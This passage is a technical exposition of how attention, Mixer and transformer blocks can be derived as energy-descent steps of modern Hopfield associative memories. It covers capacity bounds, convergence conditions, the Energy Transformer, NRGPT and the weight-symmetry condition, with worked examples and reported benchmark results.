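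## Attention as one step of memory retrieval

The Mixer derivation puts the normalisation in the visible group. Putting it in the hidden group instead gives attention.

### The softmax update

Krotov and Hopfield call this case model B. Its Lagrangians are

L_v = ½‖v‖² and L_h = (1/β) log Σ_μ exp(βh_μ)

(They set β = 1.) The visible activation is then the state itself, g = v, and the hidden activation is f = softmax(βh). If the hidden neurons settle instantly, so that h = ξv, the effective energy is

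E = ½‖v‖² − (1/β) log Σ_μ exp(β ξ_μ·v)

and a full step of length τ_v gives

v′ = ξᵀ softmax(βξv)

The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, with most of the weight on those that best match the old state. The old state affects only these weights, because this model keeps its full decay term.

Completing the square makes the energy easier to picture:

E = −(1/β) log Σ_μ exp(½β‖ξ_μ‖²) exp(−½β‖v − ξ_μ‖²)

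Each pattern adds a bell-shaped bump centred on itself and about 1/√β wide, and the energy is low where the sum of the bumps is high. Longer patterns have taller bumps, so a long pattern can attract states that are closer to a short pattern.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) had already derived this energy in a different way in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. They started from the exponential memory of Demircigil and colleagues, whose energy is −Σ_μ exp(ξ_μ·σ), and wanted a version with continuous states that could serve as a layer in a deep network. They took the logarithm of the sum and added ½‖v‖² to keep the state bounded.

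Krotov and Hopfield object that taking the logarithm is "a heuristic step" that obscures the connection with dense associative memories. In their derivation, choosing the Lagrangians determines the energy through the general formula, and ½‖v‖² is the visible group's energy. However, the logarithm still appears in their choice of L_h, and it is hard to avoid. With L_h = Σ_μ exp(h_μ), the energy would be ½‖v‖² − Σ_μ exp(ξ_μ·v), which has no lower bound because the exponential outgrows the square. For states of ±1, the logarithm does not affect recall because ½‖v‖² is constant and the logarithm preserves order, so both energies rank the states identically. The objection therefore concerns how Ramsauer and colleagues derived the energy and does not affect their theorems.

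### Why the full step is safe

The tangent argument for memories with decay already shows that a full step cannot raise this energy. Ramsauer and colleagues reach the same result with the concave–convex procedure, a general method for minimising the sum of a convex and a concave function. The term ½‖v‖² is convex, and the negative log-sum-exp term is concave. Replacing the concave term with its tangent at the current state v gives a quadratic that equals the energy at v and is never below it. A full step moves the state to the minimum of this quadratic, ξᵀ softmax(βξv).

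A step of twice the full length lands on the opposite side of the bowl at the same height as the start, and any shorter step lands lower. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* uses this to show that a step of length sτ_v lowers the energy by at least ½s(2 − s) times the squared distance between v and ξᵀ softmax(βξv), for any s between 0 and 2. This guaranteed drop is largest at s = 1, which is the attention step. For general convex Lagrangians, the energy is guaranteed not to rise only for steps up to s = 1.

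A falling energy does not by itself determine where the state ends up. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the limit points are stationary points of the energy, which include saddles as well as minima. They did not settle whether the state could keep moving among these points forever, but the Łojasiewicz argument from earlier shows that it cannot.

*Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* also gives a condition under which long steps recall the same memory as continuous time. If the region around an attractor below some energy level contains no other stationary point, every start inside it leads to that attractor, both in continuous time and under repeated steps of any fixed length below 2τ_v. Outside such regions the outcomes can differ. In two-dimensional experiments with four step lengths, the discrete and continuous versions gave different outcomes at 12,727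 grid points, none of them below the estimated energy level at which the attractor's region first meets another stationary point.

### Capacity and retrieval in one step

Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if it has a sphere around it in which every state converges to one and the same fixed point, and if the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. For random patterns of length K√(d − 1) in d dimensions, they proved that with probability 1 − p the network can store at least

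√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on β, K, p and d. The number grows exponentially with d, but it can start very low. The paper works out c for two cases, both with β = 1 and p = 0.001. In 20 dimensions with K = 3, c is 3.15 and the formula guarantees 7 patterns. In 75 dimensions with K = 1, c is 1.37 and it guarantees about 11.

The dependence on β matters for transformers because attention divides its scores by √d. For d = 64, a common size for an attention head, this corresponds to β = 1/8. With K = 3 and patterns of the same length, the formula guarantees about 1.7 million patterns at β = 1 but only 7 at β = 1/8. These are lower bounds, and training can offset the smaller β by making the keys and queries longer. Still, exponential scaling alone is not enough to estimate how many patterns a given head can store.

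Whether a single step is enough depends on how well separated a pattern is. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern μ as

Δ_μ = ξ_μ·ξ_μ − (the largest ξ_μ·ξ_ν over all other patterns ν)

If M is the length of the longest pattern and r bounds the distances from ξ_μ to both the starting state and the fixed point, the error after one step is at most

2(N − 1) M exp(−β(Δ_μ − 2Mr))

where N is the number of patterns. The bound is useful only if Δ_μ is well above 2Mr. For perpendicular patterns of equal length M, Δ_μ equals M², so the state has to start within half a pattern length of its target.

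Suppose a context has 1,000 tokens, the head has 64 dimensions, and a query equals one of the keys, which has length 8. If the other 999 keys are perpendicular to the query, the matching token has a score of 64/√64 = 8 and the others have a score of 0. Softmax then gives the match a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 999), or about 75%, and spreads the rest over the other tokens. If the query and its matching key are twice as long, the score is 32 and the match gets almost all the weight. Attention can therefore retrieve one token almost exactly or blend it with others, depending on the length of the vectors.

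### Three kinds of fixed point

If a pattern is well separated from all others, the network has a fixed point close to it. If no pattern is well separated, the network has a single fixed point near the average of all patterns. Between these two cases, a group of similar patterns can share one fixed point. Ramsauer and colleagues call this shared point a metastable state, although the update converges to it and stays there.

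This is because two bumps of equal height in the energy merge into one when their centres are less than about 2/√β apart. For example, among the patterns (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0), the first two are close together.

| β | Attractors | What the network recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.37, 0) | Roughly the average of all three patterns, which is (0.33, 0) |
| 4 | (1.00, 0) and (−1.00, 0) | The average of the similar pair, or the third pattern |
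| 50 | (1.00, 0.19), (1.00, −0.19) and (−1.00, 0) | Each pattern separately |

Even at β = 50, the first attractor is at 0.19 instead of 0.2, because softmax gives every pattern a nonzero weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) treats this inexactness and the unwanted metastable states as drawbacks. It replaces softmax with functions that can output exact zeros, which allows exact retrieval and keeps capacity exponential.

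All three outcomes lower the energy, but only the last resembles remembering a particular item. The theory is equally consistent with an attention head that averages over its whole context and one that selects a single token, so only measurements on trained heads can show which they do.

### Translating the memory into attention

In a transformer, each token i of the normalised table supplies a query q_i, a key k_i and a value. Attention can be read as model B, with one query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns.

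| Memory | Attention |
|---|---|
| State v | One query, q_i |
| Stored patterns, the rows of ξ | Keys of the tokens in the context, the rows of K |
| Hidden states, h = ξv | Scores of the query against each token, Kq_i |
| Hidden activations, softmax(βh) | Attention weights |
| β | 1/√d |
| New state, ξᵀ softmax(βξv) | Weighted average of the keys |

Updating every query once in parallel gives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)K, which is the attention formula with K in place of V. Strictly, then, the update corresponds to a single attention head whose projections are identity matrices, as *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states.

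The number of hidden neurons equals the number of tokens, and the patterns last only as long as the input. In a causal language model, each token has its own memory, made up of itself and the tokens before it. The capacity theorems therefore concern how many tokens a query can separate within a context, not how many facts a model can learn in training, since those are stored in the weights.

A softmax memory can also keep its patterns in the weights. Ramsauer and colleagues built such a layer, whose stored patterns are either a learned matrix or a fixed set such as the training data. It has the same form as an MLP with a softmax activation function. In tests on drug design data, they stored the training molecules as patterns and formed the output from their known labels, so the network predicted a new molecule's properties from those of similar stored ones. This network recalls stored examples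 by construction, which is not true of ordinary self-attention.

### What the transformer adds to the memory

**Separate values.** Ramsauer and colleagues first multiply the retrieved pattern by an extra matrix, which makes the values a fixed linear function of the keys. The energy doesn't change, because the memory update happens before this multiplication. They then note that in a transformer, a single independent matrix W_V replaces the product of the key matrix and the extra matrix.

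That replacement greatly increases the number of free parameters. With 768 features and a head size of 64, W_V has 49,152 free entries, while the extra matrix has only 4,096. The values can then carry information that the keys lack, which is useful because a head can find a token by one property and pass on another. In general, however, there is no longer an energy function that decreases with every update. Consider three patterns A, B and C of equal length, at 120° to one another, and let their values be B, C and A. For large β, a query near A becomes a vector near B, then one near C, then one near A again. By symmetry, there is an exact cycle of this kind, and an energy that decreased at every step could not return to its starting value.

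One can still write down a function that the output of attention minimises. Farooq (2025), in *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks*, holds the attention weights A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) fixed and takes the energy

E(Z) = ½‖Z‖² − trace(ZᵀAV)

The energy ½‖Z‖² − trace(ZᵀAV) has its minimum at Z = AV, the attention output. The same construction works for any layer of any network, since ½‖Z‖² − trace(ZᵀY) has its minimum at Z = Y for any Y. The attention weights A must be known before the energy can be written down, so this energy doesn't explain how the query selects them or what would happen if one applied the layer again.

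**A skip connection and several heads.** The full step of model B replaces a query of length d. A transformer instead adds the combined output of its heads to a token of length C. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* gives an energy for this version. For token x_i it is

E(x_i) = −√d Σ_heads log Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q_i/√d), with q_i = W_Qᵀx_i

where each head has its own W_Q and its own keys. One gradient step of size 1 gives

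x_i′ = x_i + Σ_heads W_Q Kᵀ softmax(Kq_i/√d)

The retrieval step is multi-head attention with a skip connection if each head satisfies W_V = W_K and W_O = W_Qᵀ. Under those conditions, the derivation still holds when heads are added, because their energies sum.

The skip connection also preserves energy descent, because the energy is concave, as in the Mixer layer. Without model B's term ½‖x_i‖², the energy has no lower bound, but layer normalisation with equal positive gains restores the bound and ensures that a full step still does not raise the energy. The state of lowest energy is then a compromise between the heads and need not be one that any single head would retrieve on its own.

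**Position information.** Attention ignores the order of the tokens unless something encodes it. Some models add to each score a bias that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The energy can include this bias as a constant input to a hidden neuron. Many language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* notes that, with rotary encoding, the projections in the energy would depend on the positions of both tokens, and uses distance biases to avoid this.

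All of these guarantees assume that the keys stay fixed while one query changes. In self-attention, all tokens update at once, and each token's query is compared with a set of keys that includes its own. The update therefore changes the stored patterns that define the energy it lowered. A guarantee for all the tokens together needs an energy in which each token is both a state and a stored pattern.

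### Keeping the hidden state between layers

The derivation of attention assumes that hidden neurons settle instantly. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, drop this assumption and build the network that results. The hidden states are the attention scores, so a hidden group that takes time to settle carries scores over from one layer to the next. For layer n, their update is

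h_n = b h_{n−1} + (1 − b) K_n q_n

x_{n+1} = a x_n + (1 − a) V_nᵀ softmax(h_n)

The formulas leave out the usual division by √d, which the experiments include. The numbers a and b are the shares of the old token and the old scores that remain. In terms of the time constants, a = 1 − Δt/τ_v and b = τ_h/(τ_h + Δt). Setting both to zero gives ordinary attention without a skip connection. With b = ½, the current layer's scores count for half, the previous layer's for a quarter, the one before that for an eighth, and so on. The change adds no trained parameters and little computation.

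Masumura and Taki compared several ways of turning the differential equations into discrete steps and chose the one that contains ordinary attention as a special case. If both groups instead update from the previous state, each layer has to use the previous layer's scores, and ordinary attention is not a special case for any finite step. If the visible update uses the next state, the layer needs values computed from its own output.

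The memory interpretation also fits transformers less closely. In the two-group network, h_μ measures the match between the state and one fixed pattern. In a transformer, each layer has its own query and key matrices, so it compares tokens in a different space. The running average therefore combines scores that have only their token in common.

Masumura and Taki trained language models from scratch with a = b = ½ and compared them with models that use ordinary attention. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token, so lower is better.

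| Model | Training text | Ordinary attention | With hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | WikiText-103 | 22.87 | 20.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium (350 million) | WikiText-103 | 20.85 | 19.61 |
| LLaMA | WikiText-103 | 14.49 | 14.29 |
| LLaMA | CNN DailyMail | 19.36 | 18.97 |
| LLaMA | BookCorpus | 23.76 | 23.50 |

The small GPT-2 with a hidden state slightly outperforms the ordinary medium GPT-2, which has almost three times as many parameters. For LLaMA, a more refined architecture, the gains are smaller, between 1% and 2%. The tables give one number per setting, with no spread between runs, so the smallest differences are hard to judge.

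The results on images are mixed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the largest vision transformer improved from 72.9% to 75.8% with a = b = ½, while the smallest fell from 73.1% to 72.0%. On ImageNet, a mid-sized model rose from 76.1% to 77.1% with a = b = 0.7. Masumura and Taki then kept the ImageNet models fixed and trained a linear classifier on their outputs for four other datasets. Accuracy rose by 13 points on both flowers and food and by 36 points on cars, but fell from 95.0% to 83.6% on dogs.

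These comparisons change two things at once. The modified blocks carry over scores, and they weight the token and the attention output so that the two shares add up to one, whereas an ordinary block adds the attention output to the whole token. Masumura and Taki varied a and b separately only for the smallest vision transformer on CIFAR-100. With a = ½, accuracy was 71.2% without carried-over scores, 72.1% at b = ½ and 70.8% at b = 0.3, so the benefit is no larger than the jumps between neighbouring settings. Every combination they tried scored below the ordinary model's 73.1%. Accuracy was still 66.1% at b = 1, where a layer's own scores are not used, so the task evidently depends little on precise retrieval. This test does not establish which of the two changes helped GPT-2.

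### Why carried-over scores help

Masumura and Taki's explanation is that scores from earlier layers, where the tokens still differed, keep the attention weights uneven. This counters a known weakness of deep transformers. Attention replaces tokens with averages of tokens, which makes them more alike. Their scores then become alike too, so the weights become nearly uniform and the next layer averages even more strongly. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that in a network made only of attention layers, the differences between tokens can shrink to roughly their cube at each layer.

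With carried-over scores, the corresponding upper bound on the differences between tokens shrinks only by a constant factor per layer. A larger bound allows the tokens to stay distinct but does not guarantee that they do. Measurements in untrained attention-only networks are more convincing. After three layers, the relative size of the differences was 0.0008 with ordinary attention and 0.80 with the hidden state. After 12 layers, it was about 0.000002 and 0.40, respectively.

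The effect also appears in complete, trained models. In the ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens was 1 in every layer, so many tokens pointed in exactly the same direction. With the hidden state, this peak disappeared. In small vision transformers without skip connections, the hidden state raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.6% to 80.3% at a depth of eight layers, but at 12 layers accuracy was at chance with or without it.

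Although perplexity improves, Masumura and Taki do not show that the network is a memory with an energy function. They do not tie the weights leading into and out of the hidden neurons. They acknowledge that this violates the assumption used to show that the energy decreases, and they leave finding an energy for the untied case to future work. The idea of reusing attention scores across layers also does not require Hopfield theory. As they mention, RealFormer and ReViT had already done this for engineering reasons.

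The architecture's success shows that the two-group equations can lead to useful designs. It is weak evidence that transformers work by recall, because neither perplexity nor token similarity measures whether a query approaches a stored pattern. If anything, the proposed mechanism is evidence against recall, because repeated recall draws all queries in the same basin to a single fixed point, while the hidden state seems to help by keeping tokens apart.

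## Combining layers into a whole block with one energy

A transformer block applies attention and then passes the result through an MLP. Under the conditions described so far, each sublayer lowers its own energy. The block as a whole may still lack an energy, because the MLP can raise the energy that attention lowered.

### When two descending steps go in circles

For example, the state could be two numbers, x and y, each either +1 or −1. The first sublayer sets x to −y, which minimises the energy E₁ = xy for the given y. The second sets y to x, which minimises E₂ = −xy for the given x. Starting from (1, 1), two blocks update the state as follows.

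| Sublayer | State afterwards | Its own energy |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 1) | E₁ falls from 1 to −1 |
| Second | (−1, −1) | E₂ falls from 1 to −1 |
| First | (1, −1) | E₁ falls from 1 to −1 |
| Second | (1, 1) | E₂ falls from 1 to −1 |

Each step lowers its own energy, yet the state ends where it began. No function of the state can decrease with every block, because it would have to end below its starting value. The sum of the two energies is zero everywhere, so it doesn't decrease either.

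Two energies usually conflict less completely than this. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, worked out when alternating steps on two energies f and g also lower their sum h. Both energies must curve upwards everywhere, with upper and lower limits on the curvature. One round of the two steps is

u = y − α₁∇f(y), then y′ = u − α₂∇g(u)

Ordinary gradient descent on h would evaluate both gradients at y. Here the second gradient comes from u, so the round amounts to a gradient step on h with an error. If α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ 1/L_h, the sum h cannot rise as long as

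‖∇f(y)‖ ≤ C ‖∇h(y)‖, where C = α₂/(α₂ − α₁ + α₁α₂L_g)

and L_g and L_h are the largest curvatures of g and h. (The theorem in the paper has the size of the error on the left instead of ‖∇f(y)‖. That must be a slip, because the example below contradicts it, while the lemma that follows the theorem fits the version given here.)

The condition fails near the minimum of h, where ∇h vanishes but ∇f usually does not. For example, if f = ½(y − 1)² and g = ½(y + 1)², one sublayer moves the state towards 1 and the other moves it towards −1. Their sum, h = y² + 1, has its minimum at 0. With both step sizes at ½, each round gives y′ = (y − 1)/4.

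| Rounds | y | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −0.125 | 1.016 |
| 3 | −0.281 | 1.079 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 1.103 |

The joint energy falls while the state is far from the minimum, then rises slightly as the state settles at −1/3. The condition guarantees descent outside the interval from −1/3 to 1/5, and in this example h rises everywhere inside it. With step sizes of 0.1, the interval shrinks to about 0.05 on either side of zero.

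Yang and colleagues applied this analysis to a simplified transformer. Their attention energy is low when tokens are close together. They replace the MLP with a single linear map followed by ReLU, and treat ReLU as a constraint that gives negative values infinite energy. With symmetric weight matrices, a layer lowers the joint energy except in certain regions, which get smaller as the step sizes do.

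They also built 12-layer models of this kind to classify texts such as film reviews as positive or negative. Averaged over 200 test samples, the energy fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. This is encouraging for models designed to fit the theory, but the energy may still have risen for some individual inputs, and the test did not include standard transformers.

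### Running attention and the MLP side by side

The conflict between sublayers disappears if both read the same input and the block adds their updates:

Y = X + Attention(LN(X)) + MLP(LN(X))

Both updates are then gradients at the same point, so their sum is the gradient of the summed energy. In the example with two parabolas, adding the two half-size steps takes the state straight to the minimum. Dehmamy and colleagues point out that the language models GPT-J and PaLM also use this arrangement and perform well.

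Running the sublayers in parallel does not solve attention's other problem, that the keys change along with the queries. The Energy Transformer of Hoover and colleagues deals with this by starting from an energy for all tokens together. For one attention head, it is

E = −(1/β) Σ_C log Σ_{B≠C} exp(β k_B·q_C) − Σ_B Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·g_B)

Here g_B is token B after layer normalisation, k_B = W_Kᵀg_B is its key and q_B = W_Qᵀg_B is its query. With several heads, the first term is summed over them. This term is low when each token's query closely matches the keys of a few others. The second term replaces the MLP with a dense associative memory that acts on each token separately.

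The tokens follow the gradient with respect to their normalised versions:

τ dx_A/dt = −∂E/∂g_A

In the attention energy, g_A appears in A's own query and also as a key for every other token. Differentiating therefore produces two sums. If p_AC is the attention weight that token A gives to token C, attention contributes

Σ_{C≠A} p_AC W_Q k_C + Σ_{C≠A} p_CA W_K q_C

The first sum is ordinary attention with W_Q k_C as the value. The second sum, which ordinary attention lacks, moves token A so that its key better matches the queries of the tokens that attend to it.

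An example with two tokens that attend only to each other shows why the second sum matters. Suppose the matrix W_QW_Kᵀ rotates a vector by 90°. With the first sum alone, each token moves toward a target 90° ahead of the other token. If the two tokens start equal, both move in a circle forever, so no energy can keep falling. The second sum adds a 90° rotation in the opposite direction, which cancels the first sum, so the tokens stay where they are.

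With both sums in place, the descent proof is the same as for the two-group network. The rate of change of E is a sum of non-positive terms −(1/τ)(∂E/∂g_A)ᵀH_A(∂E/∂g_A), one for each token, where H_A is the Hessian of the layer-normalisation Lagrangian.

This proof is for continuous time, and the argument for full steps does not carry over. That argument required the energy to be minus a convex function of the normalised state, but the score k_B·q_C multiplies two tokens that both move, which breaks convexity. A full step can then raise the energy. For example, four tokens repel one another if each key is the negative of the query. Here β = 0.1, the tokens are normalised to length 1, and three of them point in almost the same direction while the fourth points in the opposite one. Attention is nearly uniform, so each of the three is pushed towards the other side. If the tokens are short before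 normalisation, for example 0.1 long, a full step reverses all three at once. All four then point the same way, and the energy rises from about −44.1 to −39.9. The Energy Transformer's guarantee therefore holds only for sufficiently short steps.

### What the Energy Transformer did in tests

Hoover and colleagues first trained the network to complete images. They cut each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, masked half of them, and applied a single block 12 times. The network restored textures and object edges well but missed some larger structure, such as one eye of a white dog. Because tokens stay in the same space, the decoder can turn the updates at any step into pictures. In the early steps, nearly all the useful signal for masked patches came from attention, which brings in information from the visible patches. In later steps, it came from the memory module, which sharpened the result.

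They also tested the network on graphs, treating each node as a token. In the first task, it looked for anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent accounts or fake reviews, in four datasets with two amounts of training data each. The Energy Transformer had the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) in six of the eight settings, mostly by small margins. In the second task, it classified whole graphs, mostly molecules and proteins. It beat the best earlier result on seven of eight datasets, in one case raising accuracy from 78.4% to 99.8%. But Hoover and colleagues stacked several blocks for this task, so the network with the strongest results doesn't have one energy function covering all its blocks.

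The second attention term doubles the arithmetic in attention, while repeating one block saves parameters. Later work used the design for other reconstruction problems. For example, *Operator Learning for Reconstructing Flow Fields from Sparse Measurements* (2025) applied it to recovering a fluid's flow from a few measurements.

### One energy for several hidden groups

The Energy Transformer obtains its energy by repeating a single block. The many-layer network of Krotov has different weights in each layer and still has one energy. Let ξ_ℓ be the matrix from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ. Each layer then obeys

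τ_ℓ dx_ℓ/dt = ξ_ℓ g_{ℓ−1} + ξ_{ℓ+1}ᵀ g_{ℓ+1} − x_ℓ

and the energy of the whole network is

E = Σ_ℓ [x_ℓ·g_ℓ − L_ℓ] − Σ_ℓ g_ℓ·ξ_ℓ g_{ℓ−1}

A feed-forward network has only the first term on the right of the first equation. The energy also requires the second term, which provides feedback from later layers to earlier ones. A change in layer 5 can therefore alter layer 4, and the layers keep adjusting to one another until they settle.

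Krotov illustrates feedback with a neuron that detects an animal's eye. If the local evidence is unclear, a signal from higher layers that there is a tail elsewhere in the image can help determine whether the neuron activates. In this hierarchical memory, the lower layers store parts and the higher layers store ways of combining them, so many memories can share the same parts. Krotov suggests making the higher layers faster, so that input information reaches the top before the input layer has changed much. He knew of no formula for how many memories such a network can hold.

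**A Mixer with parallel mixing.** Karakida and colleagues rearranged a three-layer version of this network by putting the visible neurons in the middle. One hidden group performs token mixing and the other performs channel mixing. Since each connects only to the visible neurons, we can eliminate both as before. The visible state is the whole table X of patches and channels. Without decay and with a full time step, the update is

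Y = X + W₁ᵀφ(W₁G) + φ(GW₃ᵀ)W₃

where G is the normalised table. This is a Mixer block with tied weights in which both mixing steps read the same input. Its energy is the sum of the two mixing energies:

E = −Σ_i Σ_μ F(row μ of W₁ · column i of G) − Σ_s Σ_ν F(row ν of W₃ · row s of G)

With ReLU, each part is the negative of a convex function of G, so the earlier proof for full steps covers the entire block, and repeating the block never raises E. The proof does not apply with GELU, which Karakida and colleagues used for image classification.

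One step of their derivation needs correcting. They start with hidden neurons that each connect to the whole table, then make the token-mixing weights the same for every channel. Taken literally, this would make each hidden neuron sum over all the channels, which a Mixer does not do. The update they arrive at instead requires a separate copy of each token-mixing neuron for every channel and of each channel-mixing neuron for every patch.

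To test the network as a memory, a continuous-time version was trained to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. It had 784 visible neurons and 900 neurons in each hidden group. The trained network moved from random starting states to low-energy states, and its energy fell along the way. The design does less well as an image classifier, because tying the weights lowers the parallel Mixer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 12 percentage points.

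**iMixer.** Ota and Taki kept Krotov's original order, in which the visible neurons connect to a middle group and the middle group connects to a top group. If z is the input to the middle group from the visible neurons and F(x) is the feedback that it receives by way of the top group, its settled state x satisfies

x = z + F(x)

iMixer solves this equation approximately by repetition, starting from x = z and replacing x with z + F(x) several times. This converges if F always brings two different inputs closer together, which Ota and Taki encourage by limiting the size of the weights. They put this loop in the token-mixing half of a Mixer and left channel mixing unchanged. The two halves still run in sequence, so the block does not have a single energy.

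| Dataset and model size | Ordinary Mixer | iMixer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Food-101, small | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, small | 73.9% | 74.1% |

Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest gain is for the large model on CIFAR-10, where accuracy varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points over ten runs. The energy is unlikely to explain the gain, because the small model scored between 88.5% and 88.6% with one, two or four repetitions, even though one was not enough to reach the settled state. A single repetition amounts to an ordinary skip connection around two extra matrices, so the added weights may account for the gain.

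### A language model with an energy for each token

In a language model that predicts the next token, each token may depend only on earlier ones. This rules out the Energy Transformer's second attention term, which updates each token using the later tokens that attend to it. But ordinary masking of later tokens breaks the descent guarantee.

Dehmamy and colleagues therefore gave every token its own energy in their model NRGPT. For token A it is

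E_A = −(1/β) Σ_heads log Σ_{B<A} exp(β g_BᵀJg_A) + E_MLP(g_A)

where each head has its own matrix J in place of separate query and key matrices, and a learned weight that the formula leaves out. All tokens move at the same time, each down its own energy. The first token depends on no other, so its energy falls and its normalised state settles. The second token then has a fixed energy to descend, and it settles too, followed by the third and so on through the text. Until the earlier tokens have settled, a token's energy can rise as well as fall. Strictly, the earlier tokens only approach their resting states, so small rises remain possible even late in the process.

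The guarantee of descent also requires the matrix that multiplies the gradient, called the inference rate, to be a positive multiple of the normalisation's gains. Dehmamy and colleagues report that models with guaranteed descent do not necessarily perform best. A model with an unrestricted inference rate, applied 100 times, solved nested arithmetic problems with 100% accuracy, and its energies still settled for the 64 tokens they examined. Training can therefore lead to convergence that the theory does not guarantee, at least on a simple task.

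For one version of the MLP, they chose the energy −gᵀW₂φ(W₁g), with independent weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Its gradient contains the ordinary MLP and a second network, which they call "somewhat odd", built from the transposed matrices. As with attention, deriving the layer from an energy adds a term that the standard layer lacks.

On the arithmetic task, NRGPT needed 24,000 or 30,000 parameters, depending on the version, which is about as many as the 23,000 needed by a comparable ordinary block applied repeatedly. General web text was harder. The table compares the best models of roughly equal size, with perplexity calculated from their loss on held-out text.

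| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT with 12 different blocks | 124 million | 18.7 |
| One ordinary parallel block, applied 6 times | 126 million | 21.8 |
| NRGPT, one block applied 6 times | 128 million | 27.1 |

Replacing the stack with one repeated parallel block thus raised perplexity by about 3, and requiring the block to come from an energy raised it by another 5. Some of the second increase may reflect tuning, since Dehmamy and colleagues found NRGPT more sensitive to training settings. NRGPT also needed up to twice as much computation per step as the repeated ordinary block. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, NRGPT scored highest at 29.3%, compared with 28.0% for GPT and 26.0% for the repeated block. Guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about these scores.

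An energy could in principle be used to determine when a language model should stop computing, but NRGPT's energies are unreliable for this while all tokens are changing. If the earlier tokens stayed fixed, each new token's energy would fall steadily, but the model would have to process tokens one after another. Bacvanski and colleagues propose an analog circuit for next-token prediction in which one visible vector interacts with two dense memories, one formed from the context and one learned in training.

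*Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) uses NRGPT's energies to predict how hard people find a text to read. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) cites a workshop paper on training an energy transformer by equilibrium propagation, which trains a network using the states it settles into. Krotov had suggested this method for hierarchical memories in 2021.

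### Repeating one block or stacking different ones

If a block has an energy and its steps meet the conditions for lowering it, a network that repeats the block lowers the same energy each time. In a stack of different blocks, each block has its own energy, and the circular example with x and y applies to two blocks just as it does to two sublayers.

One can still say how far a stack is from having a common energy. Let x₀ be the input, x_ℓ the state after block ℓ and E_ℓ that block's energy. If each of L blocks lowers its own energy, adding up the inequalities gives

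E_L(x_L) ≤ E₁(x₀) + Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L−1} [E_{ℓ+1}(x_ℓ) − E_ℓ(x_ℓ)]

Each bracket is the change in energy from replacing the current block's energy with the next block's while the state stays fixed. If the same block is repeated, every bracket is zero. If neighbouring blocks have similar energies, the brackets are small and the stack behaves approximately like repeated descent. Otherwise, the brackets can outweigh the total energy decrease from the blocks' updates. This comparison also requires a fixed zero point for each energy, because adding a constant to E₄ changes two of the brackets without changing what block 4 does.

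The number of blocks remaining decreases through any stack, but it is the same for every input, so it can't be used to distinguish a stored pattern from any other state. Krotov's hierarchical memory has a more useful energy, even though its layers have different weights. Feedback between layers makes this energy possible, and a standard forward pass has no such feedback.

Running each layer several times can also help networks that have no energy. Karakida and colleagues trained Mixers on CIFAR-10 with every mixing layer run four times in a row. Compared with running each layer once, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for the ordinary Mixer, 1.6 for the parallel Mixer with free weights and 1.3 for the parallel Mixer with tied weights. Only the tied version is derived from an energy, so having an energy cannot explain all three gains.

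The results were different when the networks were trained with single passes and only the last mixing layer was then repeated. The parallel Mixer with free weights lost substantial accuracy as the repetitions increased, while an otherwise identical Mixer with tied weights kept its accuracy over many repetitions.

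## Why the energy needs symmetric weights, and what symmetry costs

Every descent proof so far assumes that the matrix leading out of the hidden neurons is the transpose of the matrix leading in. Trained Mixers and transformers do not satisfy this assumption. So we need to know how much of it the energy requires, and how much accuracy a network loses when its weights satisfy it.

### The condition on each hidden neuron

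Let a_μ be the incoming weights of hidden neuron μ (a row of W₁) and b_μ its outgoing weights (a column of W₂). The layer then adds

Δ(g) = W₂σ(W₁g) = Σ_μ b_μ σ(a_μ·g)

to its input. If Δ is the downhill slope of an energy, so that Δ = −∂E/∂g, its Jacobian must be symmetric. The Jacobian is Σ_μ σ′(a_μ·g) b_μa_μᵀ, which gives the condition

Σ_μ σ′(a_μ·g) (b_μa_μᵀ − a_μb_μᵀ) = 0 for every g

Im and colleagues derive the same condition for networks that reconstruct their input. If the activation is ReLU or GELU and no two neurons have incoming weights along the same line, the slopes σ′(a_μ·g) vary with g independently enough that the terms cannot cancel for every g. Each bracket must then be zero, which requires b_μ to be a multiple of a_μ.

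A hidden neuron may therefore add only the direction it responds to, scaled by some number c_μ. The energy is −Σ_μ c_μ F(a_μ·g). If c_μ is positive, a ReLU layer can absorb it by rescaling both weight vectors, so the weights are tied. If c_μ is negative, the energy still exists, but it rises towards pattern μ, so the pattern repels the state, and the proof for full steps no longer applies. Layer normalisation loosens the condition slightly, because adding the same constant to every coordinate of b_μ only shifts the mean and is therefore allowed. For channel mixing in Mixer-B/16, the condition still replaces a free matrix of 2.36 million weights with a few thousand multipliers and constants.

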